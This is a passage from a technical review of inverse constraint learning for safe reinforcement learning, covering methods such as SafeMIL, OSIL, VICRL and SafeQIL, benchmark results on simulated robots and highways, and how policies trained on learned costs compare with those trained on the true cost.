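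CF-KKT also depends on an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations rose on every robot, from 15 steps to 89 on the ant with limited joint speeds. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, and a network can predict the reward well while getting its slope wrong.

### From a learned constraint to a barrier function

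Examples of unsafe behaviour can also come from a controller that ignores safety. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai assume that the learner has a reference controller of this kind, which heads for the goal. They attribute any departure by the expert from that controller to safety. This inference again relies on optimality, but uses the controller in place of the reward.

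Their aim is the safety filter mentioned earlier, in the form of a control barrier function. This is a function $B(s)$ that is at least 0 in a set of safe states and for which some action always satisfies

$$\dot B(s,a)\ge-\alpha\big(B(s)\big),$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The agent may approach the edge of the safe set, but only ever more slowly. Suppose a robot sets its own velocity, $B$ is its distance to an obstacle in metres, and $\alpha(B)=B$ per second. At 2 metres it may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres at up to 10 centimetres per second, so it never arrives. The filter allows only actions that meet this condition.

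The method alternates between training two networks. It trains a constraint network to distinguish the expert's states from those the filtered controller visits. It then uses this network to label trajectories of the unfiltered controller, and trains a barrier network on those labels to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and to meet the condition on its rate of change. The trained barrier network is not guaranteed to be a true barrier function everywhere.

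For an inverted pendulum and a simple car, filters trained on learned labels had collisions in 0.2% and 1.8% of runs, close to the 0.6% and 0.3% for filters trained on true labels. A robot moving on a plane had no collisions with either kind of label but reached its goal slightly less often with learned labels. The quadrotor, a drone with a six-dimensional state, had collisions in 17% of runs with learned labels, compared with 1.5% with true labels. Training without a shortcut in the search for safe actions was slower but reduced the 17% to 9%.

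Yang and Sibai also tested two ways to get unsafe examples from the demonstrations alone, without using the controller or a reward. One labels states at the edge of the recorded data as unsafe, and the other labels states that follow from actions the expert would rarely take. On the plane, the edge method avoided every collision but reached the goal in under 10% of runs, because it also labelled areas the expert had covered as unsafe. On the quadrotor, both methods had collisions in at least 65% of runs. Unfamiliar states are poor examples of danger unless the expert would have had some reason to go there.

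### Recordings marked as bad

Sometimes recordings of unsafe behaviour already exist. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives the examples of vehicle accidents and toxic chatbot replies reported by users. A person can label such a recording as unsafe without identifying the harmful step, which takes far less effort than scoring every step.

This differs from the central case because the learner has no reward and no set of safe demonstrations. It has only these non-preferred recordings and a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. But the labels identify harm directly, so the learner no longer has to infer it from what a supposedly perfect expert avoided.

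Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, treat the unlabelled recordings as a mixture. Suppose a share $q$ of their steps comes from bad behaviour with occupancy $\rho_N$ and the rest from good behaviour with occupancy $\rho_P$. The occupancy of the whole set is then $\rho_U=q\rho_N+(1-q)\rho_P$, which gives

$$\frac{\rho_P}{\rho_U}=\frac{1-q\,\rho_N/\rho_U}{1-q}.$$

A classifier that separates bad recordings from unlabelled ones provides the ratio $\rho_N/\rho_U$, just as GAIL's classifier compares the learner with the expert. If $q=0.5$ and a step makes up 3% of the bad recordings and 2% of the unlabelled ones, the formula gives 0.5, so the step is half as common in good behaviour as in the mixture. SafeDICE uses the logarithm of the formula's result as a kind of reward, trains another network to account for later steps, and then clones the unlabelled actions, giving more weight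 to those that good behaviour would include.

Jang and colleagues' formula subtracts the bad behaviour from the mixture. *UNIQ* (2024) has a related aim. It trains a policy to differ as much as possible from the one that produced the bad recordings, and uses the unlabelled set to help estimate that difference.

### Comparing bags of recordings

SafeMIL uses multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags, instead of to single items. It draws one bag of $K$ recordings from the bad set and another from the unlabelled set. If half the unlabelled recordings are safe, an unlabelled bag of eight contains at least one safe recording with probability $1-0.5^8$, or 99.6%. As long as all the bad recordings are about equally harmful, an unlabelled bag with a safe recording in it has a lower average cost than the bad bag.

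SafeMIL trains a cost network, which outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each step, to give bags of pieces from bad recordings a higher average cost than bags of unlabelled pieces. Each bag holds 128 pieces of 5 or 10 steps. Many pieces of a bad recording are harmless, but the average over a large bag should still be higher. SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled recordings, giving each a weight that shrinks exponentially as its learned cost grows.

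Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled recordings. Three tasks each used a different robot with a speed limit. In the other three, a simple robot had to circle an area, reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. The table gives the average cost per episode minus that of a reference policy trained with the true reward and cost. The column for single recordings shows a method that ranks individual recordings against each other instead of ranking bags of them.

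| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | Single recordings | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest on four tasks and came close to the reference policy on two of them. On the circle task, ranking single recordings worked much better than SafeMIL. The negative numbers for the button task mean every method was safer than the reference policy, so knowing the true cost did not guarantee a safe result there. The averages also obscure bad episodes, since SafeMIL's extra cost in the worst fifth was 56 for the swimmer and 107 for the circle task.

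The evidence that bags cause the gains is mixed. Larger bags made the swimmer safer, but on the goal task, bags of one or eight did slightly better than larger ones.

SafeDICE was clearly safer than plain cloning only on the walker and circle tasks. Burnwal and colleagues suggest in their later paper on OSIL that SafeDICE performs worse when recordings vary in cost instead of being clearly good or bad. That can't be the whole explanation, because the unlabelled set in these tests contained only recordings from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters.

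### OSIL's cost model and policy

OSIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, accepts unlabelled recordings with any level of cost, provided they earn high reward. Its cost model uses an encoder to turn each state and action into a unit vector, and a linear layer to turn that vector into a cost $\tilde c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The total cost of a five-step piece $\tau$ of a recording is $C(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\tilde c(s_t,a_t)$.

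Training compares a piece $\tau_N$ of a bad recording with an unlabelled piece $\tau_U$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the probability that one item beats another, gives the probability that the bad piece is the more costly:

$$p=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\log p .$$

If the model gives the bad piece a cost of 3 and the other a cost of 2, then $p=0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. With the costs reversed, the loss is 1.31. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the unlabelled set contains dangerous recordings too, but the comparisons only need to be right on average.

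A contrastive loss shapes the encoder. For two steps $t$ and $t'$ from the same piece, with vectors $z_t$ and $z_{t'}$, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cont}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_t\cdot z_{t'}/\eta)}{\sum_k\exp(z_t\cdot z_k/\eta)},$$

where $k$ runs over the steps in the batch and $\eta$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. It pulls the vectors of neighbouring steps together and pushes those of other pieces apart, so neighbouring steps tend to get similar costs. This probably spreads the blame for a collision to the steps just before it, which helps to give an early warning but makes it harder to find the step that did the harm. Without this loss, the policies had higher costs on every task except the swimmer.

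The policy has no reward to maximise, so OSIL imitates the unlabelled recordings, which already earn high reward, and adds a penalty for expected harm:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term is behaviour cloning. In the second, a critic estimates the total learned cost from the starting state $s_0$. The weight $\alpha$ grows when the policy's first action has a higher estimated cost than the recorded one. If the difference is 1 in every starting state, $\alpha$ is 2.7 times its base value.

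Burnwal and colleagues justify the cloning term with a proof that a policy close to the recorded behaviour can't lose much reward. The proof requires closeness in every state, but training only ensures it on average over the recorded states. Their derivation also starts from a cost limit that does not appear in the final loss, so OSIL's weight is not a true Lagrange multiplier. A user who wants a safer policy therefore has to increase the base weight and test again.

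### How OSIL compares with knowing the cost

OSIL's tests used the same six tasks as SafeMIL's, with 50 bad recordings. Averaged over the six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best alternative, though the comparison did not include SafeMIL. OSIL's policies were about as safe as a policy trained on the same unlabelled recordings with the true reward and cost added.

Burnwal and colleagues also ran OSIL with the true cost in place of the learned one, to isolate the effect of having to infer it. The results were almost identical on the three speed-limit tasks, but the true cost gave better results on the circle task. On the goal and button tasks, the policies trained with the learned cost were safe but earned less reward, possibly because the model had marked some harmless behaviour as risky. The learned cost, summed over whole recordings, matched the true totals well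 for the walker, the ant and the circle task, but only partly for the other three.

On the circle task, OSIL's performance fell gradually as the number of bad recordings was reduced from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but it stayed ahead of the alternatives at every size. A smaller set of bad recordings covers fewer kinds of failure, and OSIL tends to permit the ones that are missing. A classifier trained on safe demonstrations tends to make the opposite error and forbid behaviour that is safe.

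OSIL still beat the alternatives when 20% of the bad recordings were mislabelled draws from the unlabelled set, but its results got worse as that share rose towards 50%. When the bad set contained recordings that were both harmful and unsuccessful, and the unlabelled set covered every combination of reward and cost, no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. An agent can fail at a task in many ways, and a few examples can't cover them all or show that harm was the reason for the label.

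The non-preferred recordings earn high reward by definition, so they mostly show violations that increase reward. A learner that knew the reward could also have found these violations by looking for trajectories that earn more reward than the expert's. A hazard in an unrewarding dead end would appear in the recordings only by accident. People can supply the missing examples by labelling the agent's own behaviour as it learns, but this takes more of their time.

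### Language models

The same question comes up when developers train language models. Here, a demonstration is a good reply to a prompt, and nobody has written down a function that scores replies. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations, corresponds to behaviour cloning. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to such demonstrations to align a model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review the research that connects the two fields in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

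The model's own replies are easy to produce in any number as contrast examples, but they differ from human demonstrations in many ways unrelated to harm, such as length, vocabulary and punctuation. A classifier can separate the two groups by style alone, and a model that trains against it then learns to sound like the demonstrators without becoming any less harmful. The robots' classifiers had the same problem, because they measured resemblance to the expert instead of safety.

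Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limit the classifier to a small set of features that describe each response as a whole. Their method, PARED, trains a lightweight classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own samples using these features, and the classifier's output becomes the reward. A person can inspect this reward much more easily than one from a large network that reads the full text. However, the classifier cannot learn to recognise a kind of harm that none of the features reflects, however much it is trained.

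Wiliński and colleagues used the reward both to choose the best of several replies from a finished model and to train the model while the classifier kept adapting to its new outputs, much as in GAIL. Both uses brought improvements, whether they started from a base model or one that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The method could also teach a single model to adapt its replies to different audiences.

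PARED learns a reward, without a separate cost or a limit on that cost. High scores on a reply's other features can therefore make up for a harmful feature, which a constraint would not allow. Toxic replies reported by users could supply the missing evidence about harm. Burnwal and colleagues name the moderation of language models as a possible use for OSIL, but they have tested their methods only on simulated robots.

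## How much worse is the result than training with the true cost?

A learner with the true cost function can evaluate it at any state and action, including those no expert visited. It also has access to the size of each harm and the limit on the total, and it can count its own violations during training. A classifier trained on safe demonstrations provides none of this directly. Published experiments mostly measure the combined effect of lacking this information.

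### Unvisited states and the size of each harm

For the toy map with ten dead ends, recordings of the detour were consistent with 7,168 possible constraints. A learner with the true cost function could identify the right one by evaluating the function at the 13 cells in doubt. A classifier can't do this because its output measures resemblance to the expert, not harm. A true cost function for collisions also stays correct if the agent's body changes, but Qadri and colleagues showed that a learned constraint may not.

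The size of a harm matters when some harm is allowed or unavoidable. Suppose a new goal has only two routes, one through a puddle with a cost of 1 and the other over a ledge with a cost of 100. The expert in the recordings avoided both, so the classifier gives both an output near 0. With a cost limit of 0, neither route is allowed, so the sizes make no difference. With a limit of 5, an agent that has the true cost goes through the puddle. The learner treats the two routes as equally bad and chooses the one with the higher reward, which may be the ledge.

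People can supply part of this information by comparing recordings, but comparisons show only which recording is more harmful, not by how much. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* explains how this can make a dangerous policy look safe. Costs often have a heavy tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to incur further costs. Suppose nine of a policy's ten episodes have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 1,000. The average is 100, four times a limit of 25. A model trained on comparisons might give the nine episodes a cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of 3, with 0 as the border between safe and unsafe. It ranks and labels all ten episodes correctly, but its average is −0.6, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

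The paper's remedy is a margin that raises the learned cost of unsafe recordings further. If a margin of 10 raised the tenth episode's cost to 13, the average would be 0.4, and the policy would correctly count as unsafe. The margin is fixed in the first stage of training, so whoever sets it has to guess how bad the worst episodes are.

### The lost limit

Suppose the toy map has a cost limit of 0.1, so the expert may enter the hazard in one episode out of ten. The best policy uses all of this allowance, for an average reward of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3. Some of the recordings therefore pass through the hazard cell. A classifier that can only mark cells as allowed or forbidden marks this one as allowed because it appears in the expert's data. The learner then takes the short route every time. Its reward of 6 makes it look better than the expert, but its average cost is 1, ten times the limit.

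More recordings make this error more likely. With ten recordings, there is a 35% chance that none of them includes the hazard. In that case, the learner forbids the cell and earns slightly less, 3 instead of 3.3. With 40 recordings, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one includes the hazard, so the learner is almost certain to break the limit.

A graded output can represent how often the expert enters the cell, but only relative to the limit the designer sets for training. If that limit is 0.01, the output at the hazard cell has to settle at 0.9, so that each visit adds 0.1 to the cost and the learner can enter in 10% of episodes. If the output settles at 0.99 instead, an error a network could easily make, each visit adds only 0.01 and the learner can enter in every episode.

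Counting the recordings that enter the hazard could also give an estimate of the limit, but only if it were known which of the visited cells is harmful. The learner is given recordings because this is unknown. If it were known, and 4 of 40 recordings entered the hazard, the 95% confidence interval for the expert's rate would run from about 3% to 24%.

### Why demonstrations cannot reveal the scale

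Multiplying the cost function and the limit by the same positive number $k$ changes nothing about which policies are allowed:

$$J_{kc}(\pi)=k\,J_c(\pi)\le k\,d\quad\text{exactly when}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

A cost of 1 per visit with a limit of 0.1 therefore produces the same expert as a cost of 50 with a limit of 5. In the form given in Liu and colleagues' survey, the policy maximises $r-\lambda^* c$, apart from a term for randomness, where $\lambda^*$ is the best multiplier. If the cost and its limit both grow by a factor of $k$, the best multiplier shrinks by the same factor and the penalty stays the same, so it is impossible to distinguish the two versions from demonstrations, however many there are.

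The scale does affect training, however. With the multiplier update described earlier, the penalty $\mu$ that the policy effectively pays per unit of the original cost changes as follows:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\alpha k^2(\hat J_c-d)\big).$$

One factor of $k$ comes from the measured cost and the other from multiplying that cost by $\lambda$. On the toy map with a limit of 0 and $\alpha=0.8$, the penalty took four rounds to pass 3 and make the agent switch to the detour. If the learned cost of the hazard is 0.1 instead of 1, the penalty takes about 375 rounds to pass 3. If training stopped after 100 rounds, the agent would still cross the hazard every time.

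One fix is to set the limit at the expert's own learned cost, since the unknown scale cancels out. This works if the learned cost is accurate apart from its scale, but small errors on harmless steps can cause problems. Suppose the classifier assigns a cost of 0.3 to the hazard cell and 0.02 to every other step. The short route then costs 0.36 and the detour 0.14, so an expert who takes the short route in 10% of episodes has an average cost of 0.162 per episode.

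Suppose the learner finds the safe 5-step route that the expert overlooked, and the classifier treats its steps like any others. That route has a cost of only 0.10, so the learner can take the hazardous route in 24% of episodes before its average cost reaches 0.162. Taking fewer harmless steps lets it visit the hazard more often. An agent with the true cost and limit would also use the 5-step route, but would still enter the hazard in only 10% of episodes.

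### A penalty that responds to the wrong number

With a known cost, the multiplier keeps rising while violations exceed the limit, so it can make up for faults elsewhere in training. When the cost is learned, the multiplier responds only to what the classifier marks as harmful.

Suppose the true speed limit is 40 metres per second and the classifier has learned a limit of 43. An agent that drives at 42 breaks the true limit at every step, but its learned cost is 0. The multiplier therefore falls towards zero, and the agent appears to obey the limit in the training log. More training will not correct this unless new demonstrations or a better classifier change the learned limit.

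*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the robot tasks on which Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL, notes that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. A designer who can measure the true cost can try several settings and keep a policy that stays within the limit. Without the true cost, the designer would struggle to tell which resulting policy is safe.

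Liu and colleagues point out in their benchmark that Lagrangian training doesn't guarantee a policy that satisfies its constraint, so even a learner with a perfect classifier may fail to match the expert. Some of the violations in any experiment therefore come from the training algorithm and would also have occurred with the true cost.

### Violations in the robot and highway benchmark

That benchmark has five simulated robots and two versions of a highway task. Each robot has a hidden limit on its position and can earn more reward by crossing it. The highway task uses 3,041 scenes from recorded traffic on German motorways. The agent controls one car and has to reach its destination without colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. In one version the hidden rule is a speed limit of 40 metres per second, and in the other it is a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars.

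The reference agent, which also produced the demonstrations, is PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true constraint. Each table cell gives the reward a learner earned without breaking the constraint, then the share of test runs with a violation.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,478 / 0% | 870 / 47% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 11,956 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
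| Pendulum | 0.85 / 100% | 5.73 / 58% | 1.02 / 73% | 6.64 / 39% |
| Walker | 28 / 0% | 49 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
| Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 142 / 84% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
| Highway, speed | −19.3 / 14% | −0.3 / 33% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 / 19% | 3.8 / 33% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% |
| Average violation rate | 25% | 36% | 42% | 23% |

VICRL was the strongest method overall, with the highest reward on four of the seven tasks and the lowest average violation rate. It still broke the constraint in 39% of runs with the pendulum, 59% with the swimmer, and 24% and 31% on the highway, although the demonstrations contained no violations. GACL's violation rate was nearly as low, but its car often left the road. The other three methods' rewards on the highway varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 12, that the differences between these methods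 mean little.

Liu and colleagues show the reference agent's results as curves, without numbers. They conclude from the highway curves that the learners have plenty of room for improvement. On some of the easier tasks, though, learners did better than the reference agent. The learners trained only on the reference agent's best-behaved episodes, which makes this less surprising.

For the pendulum, the task's rules indicate what reward is possible. A cart has to balance a pole for up to 100 steps. It earns 0.1 per step to the right of the centre and 1 per step when it is at least 0.01 to the left, but it may not go further left than 0.015. Staying between 0.01 and 0.015 to the left would earn nearly 100 in a full episode, and balancing on the right throughout would earn 10. VICRL's average of 6.64 is below both. The strip on the left may be too narrow for any trained agent to stay in it all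 the time, but an agent could earn 10 on the right without knowing where the boundary is.

The violation rates also seem to depend on how far away the boundary is. The half-cheetah, the ant and the walker have boundaries 3 units from the origin, and VICRL violated them in at most 7% of runs. The boundaries for the pendulum and the swimmer are only 0.015 and 0.5 units away. An agent with a distant boundary may never reach it, or can satisfy the constraint even if the classifier has put the boundary in slightly the wrong place.

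On the highway, the researchers chose limits that an agent with the true constraint could handle. When they tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, even this reference agent had a high violation rate, because the car started many scenes already above the limit. With a minimum distance of 60 metres, the recommended two-second gap at the average speed, the reference agent often drove off the road to keep its distance. The final rule of 20 metres is much easier to obey, which suggests that many of the learners' violations in the table come from having to infer the rule.

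The learners also had trouble avoiding collisions, especially under the distance rule. Combining the two highway rules in one task left the violation rates about the same but lowered the rewards considerably.

### Agents with the true cost on Safety-Gymnasium

Papadopoulos and Vouros did not test SafeQIL against an agent trained on the true cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* gives results for eight methods that train on the true cost, on tasks with the same names. The table shows two of these methods alongside two that use a classifier. TRPO-Lagrangian differs from PPO-Lagrangian by updating the policy with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

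| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | TRPO-Lagrangian, true cost | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.46 / 37.62 | 18.99 / 22.87 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 21.87 / 62.97 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.60 / 19.92 | 82.62 / 6.63 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 26.29 / 5.49 |
| CarButton1 | 0.11 / 11.87 | −0.66 / 26.90 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −14.12 / 34.65 |
| CarPush2 | 0.54 / 43.32 | 0.43 / 38.63 | −0.62 / 57.20 | −9.05 / 55.80 |

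These numbers come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The agents with the true cost had a limit of 25 per episode and could incur cost up to that limit to earn more reward, while SafeQIL and VICRL learned from a person who incurred no cost. A classifier-based learner that copied this person perfectly would also incur none. The amount of training may differ too. SafeQIL trained for a million steps, whereas *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library with its own results for some of these tasks, used ten million.

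Both sets of experiments include PPO without any constraint, which allows a partial check of whether their results are comparable. On PointGoal1 and CarButton1, its costs were 8% to 27% higher in Papadopoulos and Vouros's tests than in *Safety-Gymnasium*. On CarPush2, its cost was 47 in *Safety-Gymnasium* and between 239 and 317 in their tests. The task or its training must differ in some important way between the two, so the last row of the table is not a useful comparison.

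On the other three tasks, the average cost was 23 for PPO-Lagrangian and 19 for TRPO-Lagrangian, compared with 45 for SafeQIL and 34 for VICRL. The classifier-based methods also received less reward. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL had a lower reward than all eight methods trained with the true cost, and a higher cost than seven of them. On PointCircle2, VICRL had a lower cost than any of the eight, but also the lowest reward.

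Some of this difference comes from the choice of algorithm. On PointCircle2, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian both trained with the true cost, but TRPO-Lagrangian got twice the reward and a third of the cost. VICRL builds on PPO, so PPO-Lagrangian is the fairer comparison. VICRL got 37% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian but was safer.

CarButton1 is difficult even with the true cost. None of the eight methods in *Safety-Gymnasium* earned a reward above 1.30, whereas the person with the keyboard earned 14.11 without incurring any cost. Agents that knew the cost therefore also failed to collect most of the reward that SafeQIL missed. In the *OmniSafe* results for this task, eight constrained methods, all trained on the true cost, had average costs above the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 55.50 ± 89.64, compared with 11.87 in *Safety-Gymnasium*. Because two implementations of the same method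 differ so much, the true-cost reference for this task is very uncertain.

The reference is more reliable for PointGoal1. TRPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 18.51 and a cost of 22.98 in *OmniSafe*, close to the 18.99 and 22.87 in the table. SafeQIL's reward of 5.27 is less than a third of either TRPO-Lagrangian reward, and its cost is about 50% higher.

### Where the gap is small

The gap is smallest when a single quantity determines the harm and breaking the rule earns much more reward. Speed limits fit this description because the agent's speed is visible at every step and going faster earns more reward. On six such tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lagrangian trained with the true cost had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO, so the constraint is easy to enforce once the agent knows it. Burnwal and colleagues found almost no difference between training with the learned cost and with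 the true cost on their three speed-limit tasks, although their method learns from recordings marked as bad.

The navigation tasks are harder because the obstacles move to new places between episodes. A classifier has to learn to recognise hazards in places that differ from those in the few dozen recordings it is trained on, which show someone avoiding hazards. In the main comparison in *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 14 of the 20 navigation tasks.

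The gap can also be small when the classifier is wrong, as long as the task stays the same. On the four 7-by-7 grids in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the learned constraints differed greatly from the true ones, but most methods still learned policies that closely matched the expert's. Such errors matter only when the task changes, so testing a policy on its training task tends to understate how much worse the learned cost is than the true one.

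The most informative experiments replace the learned constraint with the true one and keep everything else fixed. In the experiments of this kind described earlier, the gap between the two results was clear in Zhang and colleagues' mazes and large for Yang and Sibai's quadrotor, but negligible for their pendulum. The quadrotor's state has more dimensions than the pendulum's, so the same amount of data covers a much smaller share of its possible states.

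People can supply some of the missing information without writing down a cost function. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, they compare pairs of recordings and label each whole recording as safe or unsafe. The learner uses the labels to locate the limit. Further labels during policy training partly replace the count of violations, since they apply to what the current policy does. In the paper's experiments, training with the learned constraint came close to PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, but the method needs people who can recognise an unsafe recording.

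## What goes wrong with imperfect demonstrations, and how would anyone notice?

Liu and colleagues normally discarded any recording in which the expert broke the constraint when preparing demonstrations for their 2022 benchmark. They could recognise those recordings because they had written the constraint themselves. Someone without a cost function can't clean the data this way, and would also struggle to tell afterwards whether bad data had produced a dangerous policy.

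### Demonstrations that break the rules

Liu and colleagues also tested their four methods on faulty demonstrations. They made the expert take random actions during recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share grew, the learners broke the constraint much more often and earned less reward before doing so. The performance of GACL and BC2L dropped most. ICRL was the most robust, but it also got much worse at 80%.

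The toy map suggests why GACL is more fragile than ICRL. Suppose 20% of the recordings cross the hazard, and only the classifier's output at the hazard cell can vary. If a GACL agent always takes the short route, the ideal output is 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 0.17. The penalty is then 1.8, less than the 3 units the agent gains by crossing, so it still crosses every time. ICRL's gradient keeps lowering the output until the agent crosses only as often as the expert did, in 20% of episodes. BC2L has a multiplier that can raise the penalty, so its poor results probably have another cause.

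Random actions lead into forbidden places by accident, but people who speed or run red lights usually do so to save time. Their violations would therefore cluster on the most useful shortcuts, where the learner most needs evidence that they are forbidden, so the benchmark may understate the damage that human rule-breaking would do.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per step. The methods generally worked until the noise reached about 0.1. Moderate noise reduced violations for ICRL and BC2L, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the methods learning stricter constraints. The tolerable amount of noise must depend on the task, because the half-cheetah has far more room for error than the pendulum, which can safely earn its full reward only in a strip 0.005 wide.

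### A demonstrator who changes over time

More data should help a learner that has too few demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested this on two of their tasks by adding recordings from later sessions to the original 40, up to a total of 320. The tables give the average reward, then the average cost.

| PointGoal1 | 40 recordings | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.39 / 0 | 11.37 / 0 | 11.72 / 0 | 12.42 / 0 |
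| SafeQIL | 5.27 / 34.22 | 3.17 / 29.50 | 11.30 / 34.14 | 6.64 / 43.91 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 44.80 | 8.40 / 47.00 | 9.70 / 46.39 | 7.22 / 40.47 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.21 / 62.60 | 21.83 / 66.17 | 21.41 / 60.38 | 17.51 / 66.55 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.50 / 42.80 | −5.38 / 22.16 | −7.08 / 6.64 | 0.31 / 46.05 |
| VICRL | 21.87 / 62.97 | 0.42 / 32.99 | 21.10 / 62.90 | 12.83 / 54.76 |

| CarPush2 | 40 recordings | 80 | 160 | 320 |
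|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 7.46 / 0 | 7.92 / 0 | 8.59 / 0 | 8.96 / 0 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 / 57.20 | −3.38 / 58.10 | −2.63 / 100.13 | −1.67 / 77.28 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 / 87.97 | 0.22 / 90.95 | −0.62 / 148.19 | 1.07 / 124.97 |
| ICRL, own settings | 0.00 / 203.10 | 0.68 / 206.67 | −0.25 / 231.99 | −2.82 / 104.44 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | 1.15 / 178.81 | 0.84 / 203.40 | −3.18 / 228.45 | 1.05 / 186.36 |
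| VICRL | −9.05 / 55.80 | −0.55 / 195.57 | 0.36 / 145.74 | −7.17 / 97.10 |

The average cost rose in seven of the ten comparisons between 40 and 320 recordings. This pattern is less regular than Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest when they say that performance generally degrades as the data grow. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL earned more than twice as much reward with 160 recordings as with 40, at the same cost. They still rank the smaller set higher because their preferred measure penalises variation between runs. Each result comes from three runs, so that variation is itself uncertain, and it is sometimes very large. ICRL's cost with 320 recordings was 46.05, with a standard deviation of 59.83.

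They hypothesize that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions. The person might pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right another, so the recordings contain different actions for nearly identical states. A method that looks for a single boundary may then get it wrong, and SafeQIL may find conflicting caps for similar states.

If each larger set contains the smaller ones, the demonstrator earned an average reward of about 9.3 in the newest 160 recordings for CarPush2, 25% more than in the first 40. But this doesn't show that the change in the demonstrator harmed the learners. Recordings of the demonstrator passing an obstacle on both sides show that both sides are safe, which ought to help a method that infers constraints. SafeQIL's classifier also takes only states as input, so conflicting actions can't affect it directly.

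Papadopoulos and Vouros also retuned the methods for different data sizes, so the number of recordings was not the only thing that changed. A better test would compare 320 recordings from one consistent demonstrator with 320 from many sessions. As a remedy, Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps. This could help a policy recognise which of the demonstrator's strategies it is following.

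### Gaps in the demonstrations

If an expert visits a safe place in 2% of trips, 40 recordings have a 45% chance of not including it. With 320 recordings, the chance is 0.2%. A learner with only 40 recordings will often be unable to tell such a place from a forbidden one.

Uncertainty-aware ICRL, a method by Xu and Liu, accounts for uncertainty from both chance events and missing data. More recordings reduce the uncertainty from missing data, but not from chance events such as gusts of wind. To deal with chance, the method estimates the whole distribution of future cost instead of just its average. A constraint on bad outcomes can then rule out an action that is usually harmless but occasionally very costly.

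Papadopoulos and Vouros describe this method as robust when demonstrations are few or noisy. The method can make an agent more careful around a gap in the data, but it can't be used to tell whether the gap is dangerous.

Offline ICRL, which Liu and colleagues' survey lists among the techniques for incomplete demonstrations, learns entirely from stored recordings. Its main advantage is that a partly trained agent never has to act, so it can't do harm during training. It also suits applications that have recordings but no simulator. But the agent can't fill gaps in the recordings by trying actions itself. Even with extra recordings, policies trained with the offline method ICSDICE often broke the hidden limits in the robot tests described earlier.

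### Scores that a real user cannot compute

We know about these failures only because the researchers kept the true cost function and used it to score the policies. Papadopoulos and Vouros also used it to tune the methods towards a better trade-off between reward and true cost, which a user without the cost function could not do. They tried a range of strengths for the gradient penalty in SafeQIL's classifier, and eight weights for the regulariser in ICRL and VICRL.

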